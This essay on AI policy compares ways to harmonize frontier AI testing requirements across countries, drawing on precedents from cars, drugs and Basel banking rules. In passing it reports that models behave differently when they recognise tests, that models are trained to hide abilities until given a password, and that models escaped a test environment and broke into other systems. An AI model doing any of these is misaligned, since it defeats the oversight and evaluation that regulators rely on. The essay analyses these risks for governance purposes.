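Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval. The EU's stricter liability rules apply from 9 December. They will operate alongside the AI Act, under which developers don't need approval before release but the Commission can restrict or recall a model. Liability works well when a victim can identify the product that caused the harm and the company can pay, but badly for a catastrophe whose damages would exceed any company's assets. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) also recounts Sacks's argument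 that companies that want to slow down need no one's permission. But a company that slows down alone may lose its place to one that doesn't. Governments faced the same problem, the regulator's dilemma, in the Basel negotiations.

Capture and sincere concern are hard to tell apart here, because either could lead a top developer to ask for rules it already follows. The German carmaker that wanted compulsory catalytic converters had commercial reasons, but the converters still cleaned the exhaust. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's account of the race to the bottom but notes that his company is winning the race, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. The November proposal partly answers that objection by giving the government the power to block. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposal has had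 a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Its prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the White House could resist.

Companies also risk lawsuits if they coordinate without a law. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing development was an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work did not have to wait for one. American antitrust law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for legislation, but not rivals that privately agree to hold back their products.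 A common standard is therefore more exposed to this kind of suit the more it relies on promises between companies, as the White House accord does.

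## What the earlier cases suggest for common AI evaluation requirements

Governments that want a common rule for testing frontier AI face the choice that car, drug and bank regulators faced. They can write a text that everyone must match, set a minimum that members may exceed, or accept each other's approvals. In an invented example, three countries set different requirements for releasing a model. Country A requires 200 expert hours of testing, an outside tester and a 60-day wait. Country B requires 100 hours, allows the developer's own staff to do the testing and has no wait. Country C requires 400 hours, an outside tester and a 30-day wait. The three agree on a text that requires 200 hours, an outside tester and a 30-day wait. On the position index, that text scores 0.33 for hours, 1 for the tester and 0.5 for the wait.

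| | Country A | Country B | Country C | A model released in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 hours, outside, 60 days | 100 hours, in-house, no wait | 400 hours, outside, 30 days | 400 hours, outside, 60 days |
| Uniform rule | 200 hours, outside, 30 days | 200 hours, outside, 30 days | 200 hours, outside, 30 days | 200 hours, outside, 30 days |
| Floor | 200 hours, outside, 60 days | 200 hours, outside, 30 days | 400 hours, outside, 30 days | 400 hours, outside, 60 days |
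| Mutual recognition, developers file in B | 100 hours, in-house, no wait | 100 hours, in-house, no wait | 100 hours, in-house, no wait | 100 hours, in-house, no wait |

Under the uniform rule, average testing falls from 233 hours to 200, the average wait stays at 30 days, and B has to give up in-house testing. Under the floor, the averages rise to 267 hours and 40 days, as long as A and C keep their stricter rules. Mutual recognition leaves all three laws unchanged, but models get only B's 100 hours of in-house testing.

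The last column matters most for frontier AI, because the leading developers usually offer a model in many countries at once. These developers must already meet the strictest country's requirement on each point, so the uniform rule halves their testing and their wait. Drug companies got similar relief when the FDA shortened its required dog studies from twelve months to nine. The floor raises requirements for these developers only on models they release in B alone.

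The figures in the column hold only if each country counts tests done for the others. If none does, a release in all three takes 700 hours of testing. An agreement on what counts as an hour of testing would save developers a lot of duplicate work without lowering any country's requirement.

### Keeping a floor in place

In all four cases where requirements rose, members were free to exceed the common rule, as they are with Basel's minimum for bank capital. This approach carries over to AI fairly well. Country A can require any model offered to its residents to undergo A's tests and waiting period, wherever the developer is based, so its own developers are at no disadvantage at home. But A's businesses would get some new models a month later than B's, and they might press the government to lower its requirements to the common minimum.

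The largest member can also undermine a minimum standard. Barr warned that if the United States drops the output floor on banks' trading models, other countries will do the same. In a statement published the same day (Federal Reserve, 2026), Bowman called the American departures from Basel modest. She argued that regulators should ask whether each departure is reasonable for American banks, not whether it matches the international standard. Some departures are justified, since American law forbids bank regulators to rely on outside credit ratings, which the Basel rules use for company loans. Common AI requirements would meet similar obstacles, as the UN rules on self-driving cars did in the United States. But if each government alone judges which of its departures are reasonable, the minimum standard will bind only governments that want to follow it.

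The Basel Committee responded by grading members by name, which fixed drafting gaps more often than it removed concessions. It also counts adoption every year. In one count, adoption of the final package more than doubled, while the United States and some emerging markets lagged, according to Central Banking's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision*. Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which attempts in detail to apply Basel III to frontier AI, proposes a public dashboard of each country's progress.

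*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already publishes grades of this kind for AI, sorting countries into tiers by their rules for AI agents. The top tier requires rules on permissions, oversight and traceability, plus evidence that a regulator has acted. A country can earn that grade with lenient rules, so reviewers of A, B and C would have to go further, for example by picking one recent model in each country and checking how many hours of testing it had, who tested it and what access the testers had.

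### Accepting another country's results

Japan admitted American cars before anyone had shown that the two countries' rules protect people equally well. Proposals for AI at least set a condition. *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) recommends agreements that would let a system certified in one region operate in another if both share baseline requirements and criteria for assessing risk. Such agreements depend on that condition to keep protection equal. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* checks whether a country's accreditation body has joined the international arrangements under which such bodies recognise each other. Membership is evidence that a country's laboratories can run a given test competently, but not that its tests are as demanding as another country's.

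Two institutes could check equivalence directly. Each would first write down what it would do at each score, then test the same models without seeing the other's results. The American and British institutes came close to this with OpenAI's o1, and their results conflicted. There are few frontier models to compare, and even if two institutes reached the same decision on ten in a row, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. They could enlarge the sample with altered models, such as ones trained to hide an ability until they receive a password, because the right answer for those is known in advance.

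Drug regulation offers a halfway arrangement, in which a company sends the same studies to every regulator and each regulator makes its own decision. An AI developer could likewise file the same transcripts, tool settings and scores with A, B and C, and C could look at B's file and still refuse the model. C would need the whole file and reports of later incidents in every country, which is more than the Dutch vehicle authority offered governments that accepted its approval of Tesla's system.

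Shared files help only if others can understand the evidence in them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that without standard evaluation methods, the results of red-teaming (testers' attempts to make a model misbehave) are hard to verify or reproduce. It suggests building safety cases from modules that a developer can select and adapt for each country's rules.

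### Measuring the same things in the same way

American pesticide rules could be stricter or looser than Codex rules, depending on whether one compared residue limits or acceptable intakes. Rules on AI testing are even harder to compare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that governments increasingly name the same evaluation methods but seldom state thresholds. Only two documents in its sample mention human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do. Tests of whether people can stop or override a system appear four times, in documents from New South Wales and India. Red-teaming is more widely accepted, but the term doesn't specify what the testers are looking for.

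Mehta proposes a measure that would make hours of testing more comparable:

testing score = sum over testers of (hours × independence × access)

The independence weight is at most 1. The access weight is 1.0 for testers who can examine the model's internals, 0.7 for those who can train it further, 0.4 for those who use the public interface with higher usage limits, and 0.2 for those with only the public interface. Mehta calls the access weights placeholders. Suppose that outside testers get an independence weight of 1 and in-house staff 0.5, and that the three countries give their testers different access.

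| Country | Hours | Independence | Access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 1 | 0.2 | 40 |
| B | 100 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 50 |
| C | 400 | 1 | 0.4 | 160 |

B, the most lenient country on every requirement in its law, now scores above A. If B adopts the common text and its developers hire outside testers who get only the public interface, its score falls from 50 to 40, so a minimum meant to raise B's standard would lower it. If the text also required enough access to give the model extra training, the minimum score would be 140. B's lead over A depends on a guessed weight for in-house staff, however, and the two tie if that weight is 0.4. Governments should therefore compare hours, independence and access separately, as with residue limits and intakes, and use the product of the three mainly to catch cases like B's.

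Bank regulators ran into trouble when Basel II set a pass mark but let large banks use their own risk estimates to meet it. Mehta considers the parallel with AI exact, because developers would have the same reason to improve their scores without reducing the risk. His remedies follow Basel's. All trained evaluators would apply the same tables, developers would publish both their own figure and the standardised one, and auditors could check the inputs and penalise false ones.

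A common text could also set a minimum procedure that covers how many times testers try each task, which tools the model gets and how much access the testers have. Regulators would then act on either the developer's own result or the result of the standard procedure, whichever was more worrying. If the limit on a cyberattack test were a 30 percent success rate, a developer that reported 10 percent would still fail if the standard procedure produced 35 percent. One drawback is that developers could only hurt themselves by testing more thoroughly than the standard requires, which is a good reason to have outsiders do part of the testing.

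A fixed procedure also soon becomes unreliable, because developers can train for it and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. American regulators needed tests on the open road to expose it in 2015. AI testers need an equivalent, such as tasks the developer hasn't seen and a way to read the model's reasoning.

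### Who writes the text and who votes

Several proposals would give AI companies a formal role in writing their own rules. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). FINRA is a private non-profit that makes and enforces rules for American securities firms. Its members' fees fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. Thomas (2026) made a similar case in April in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, arguing that competition stops companies from making AI safe on their own. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* would give every member company a seat on the body's board, alongside independent directors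 approved by the supervising agency, and would let companies lend staff to the committees that write audit rules.

Giving AI companies votes on common evaluation requirements resembles ICH before 2012, when drug companies voted on guidelines as equals of the regulators. Supporters acknowledge the danger of capture but reply that companies already shape policy by lobbying out of public view. That argument strongly supports letting company experts draft in the open, but only weakly supports giving them votes. Since 2012, ICH has let company experts help draft guidelines while leaving the vote to regulators, although Basel II shows that officials voting alone can also weaken a rule.

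Researchers also disagree about who should begin. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that companies first build consensus through the Frontier Model Forum and then hand the work to standards bodies, preferably international ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects common standards to grow out of the evaluations that government institutes already run, and suggests companies would welcome some alignment between institutes. The government route fits the ICH experience better, because the regulators who ran ICH's trial of rat studies had made their own predictions and could turn companies down.

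Which countries take part matters as much. Codex gives every government a vote, and the countries outvoted on ractopamine kept their bans. Basel began with a small group that held most of the world's banking capital. Mehta thinks that alignment between the United States, the EU and one more major jurisdiction would do a lot to stop developers from shopping for lenient rules. *AI regulation* (2025), which draws on the history of competition, privacy and intellectual property law, also predicts that agreement will come through clubs of countries with similar interests. Its outlook is more pessimistic than Mehta's, because it argues that the stakes in AI are high enough to push countries towards isolation.

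### Where AI differs from the earlier cases

Only a handful of companies build frontier models. That makes them easier to supervise than thousands of farms or banks, but it gives regulators few cases to learn from. ICH's seven-year trial of rat studies covered 45 drugs and still left the error rate uncertain. If a few frontier models come out each year, it would take many years to find out whether 200 hours of testing catch more problems than 100 hours.

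AI tests are also much less mature. Regulators who limit the head injury score in a hood test know roughly how much risk of brain injury each score implies. Nobody has a similar estimate of the damage that would follow the release of a model with a given score on a cyberattack test. Any pass mark for AI is therefore closer to ICH's figure of 100 patients for a year, a round number that experts could agree on.

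Harm from AI can also reach people whose government never approved the model. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered that evaluation. A country can protect its pedestrians with a strict hood test if it can keep out cars that fail. Country C can keep a poorly tested model off its market, but that doesn't stop someone in B from using the model to attack C.

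This weakens the California effect, which works through access to a market, because a developer that uses a model only inside the company doesn't need any country's permission to sell it. It also strengthens the case for a floor, since B's leniency endangers A and C, and for applying that floor before release. Mehta's proposal covers only models that companies use internally, partly because the most capable versions usually appear there first and legal requirements there are currently weakest.

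The last difference is that AI capabilities change far faster than international standards. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for the evaluator METR that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model completes in half its attempts. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year and by nearly half during Country A's 60-day wait. The best public models reach up to 27 hours, so a rule for models that can handle 40-hour tasks would apply to the best public models about two months later. International bodies typically revise a standard every five years, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024).

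A rule with a threshold in hours would have another weakness. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equal to about four months of progress. The trend is therefore a better basis for a rule than the level, and a common text should specify when, how often and by what method members recalculate the threshold, rather than set it permanently.

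Mehta would measure a model's autonomy and reach relative to the most advanced systems of the day, and would tighten requirements when progress speeds up. But the most autonomous model today would score lower in a year and could then face lighter requirements, even though it could do as much harm as before unless defences had improved.

He also lists ways the comparison with banks fails. Auditors can check a bank's balance sheet, but no accounts exist for what a model can do. Investors reprice a weak bank every day, and a central bank can lend to it in a crisis, whereas nobody can undo the spread of a misaligned system. He concedes that his ratios could therefore give false assurance, and says pilot exercises should calibrate or disprove them. Until then, they are too uncertain to use in deciding whether a developer may release a model. *Frontier AI lab misalignment risk*, a forum post, follows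 Basel more literally by proposing that developers hold capital in proportion to how misaligned their models are. Capital can compensate some victims, but it doesn't stop an attack, and regulators have no agreed measure of misalignment on which to base the requirement.

### Whether to agree now or let national rules differ

Gasser and Mayer-Schonberger, in *On the Shoulders of Others*, argue that governments should harmonize once they know what they want to achieve and how. Before that, a uniform rule may lock them into the wrong goal or a poor way of reaching the right one. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), they illustrate the danger with the early railways, when authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected exploding boilers. They recommend rules that governments expect to revise rather than waiting,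 which they compare to letting pollution run its course before cleaning up. The economist Rajan (2025) thinks the greatest danger may be American or European regulators forcing their rules on the other, and that the world may be best served if the two keep differing.

*Scaling and sustaining standards* reaches a similar position from a study of Basel, where consensus took many years and followed highly visible bank failures, beginning with the German bank Herstatt in 1974. Its author was therefore wary of pushing for Basel-like AI standards soon, and preferred voluntary ones that would build up people and infrastructure for later. The author also expected any such effort to go worse without numerous early warnings short of catastrophe. OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems, which provides some of those warnings and weakens that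 part of the objection.

On the other side, ProMarket points out that without coordination, national AI rules diverge even when governments share aims, and that countries are writing these rules without a common language or factual base. The earlier cases support both sides to some extent. ICH has not changed its patient numbers since 1995, which is the lock-in that Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger fear, while the Basel Committee has rewritten its rules repeatedly, though usually after something went wrong. Governments have also learned less from separate rules than defenders of those rules expect. They have compared pesticide limits for decades without settling which methods are better, and the main study of European and American cars left out pedestrians.

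Any choice of precedent also deserves some suspicion. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) observes that writers on domestic AI safety rules tend to recommend whichever oversight model they studied. The precedents do agree that regulators need to hear about failures. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists authoritative accident investigation among the things that keep aviation and shipping safe, and both fields began investigating accidents without first making all their other national rules identical.

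Countries A, B and C could follow that example, keep their different requirements for two years and agree only to record how long each model was tested, who tested it, what access they had and every serious failure discovered after release. But if developers release the same models in all three countries, each model will already have had C's 400 hours and an outside tester, so the records won't show how the different requirements compare. The three governments would learn more from an experiment on a single model. An in-house team would test it for 100 hours and an outside team for 400, without seeing each other's work. The governments would then count the dangerous abilities that only one team found.
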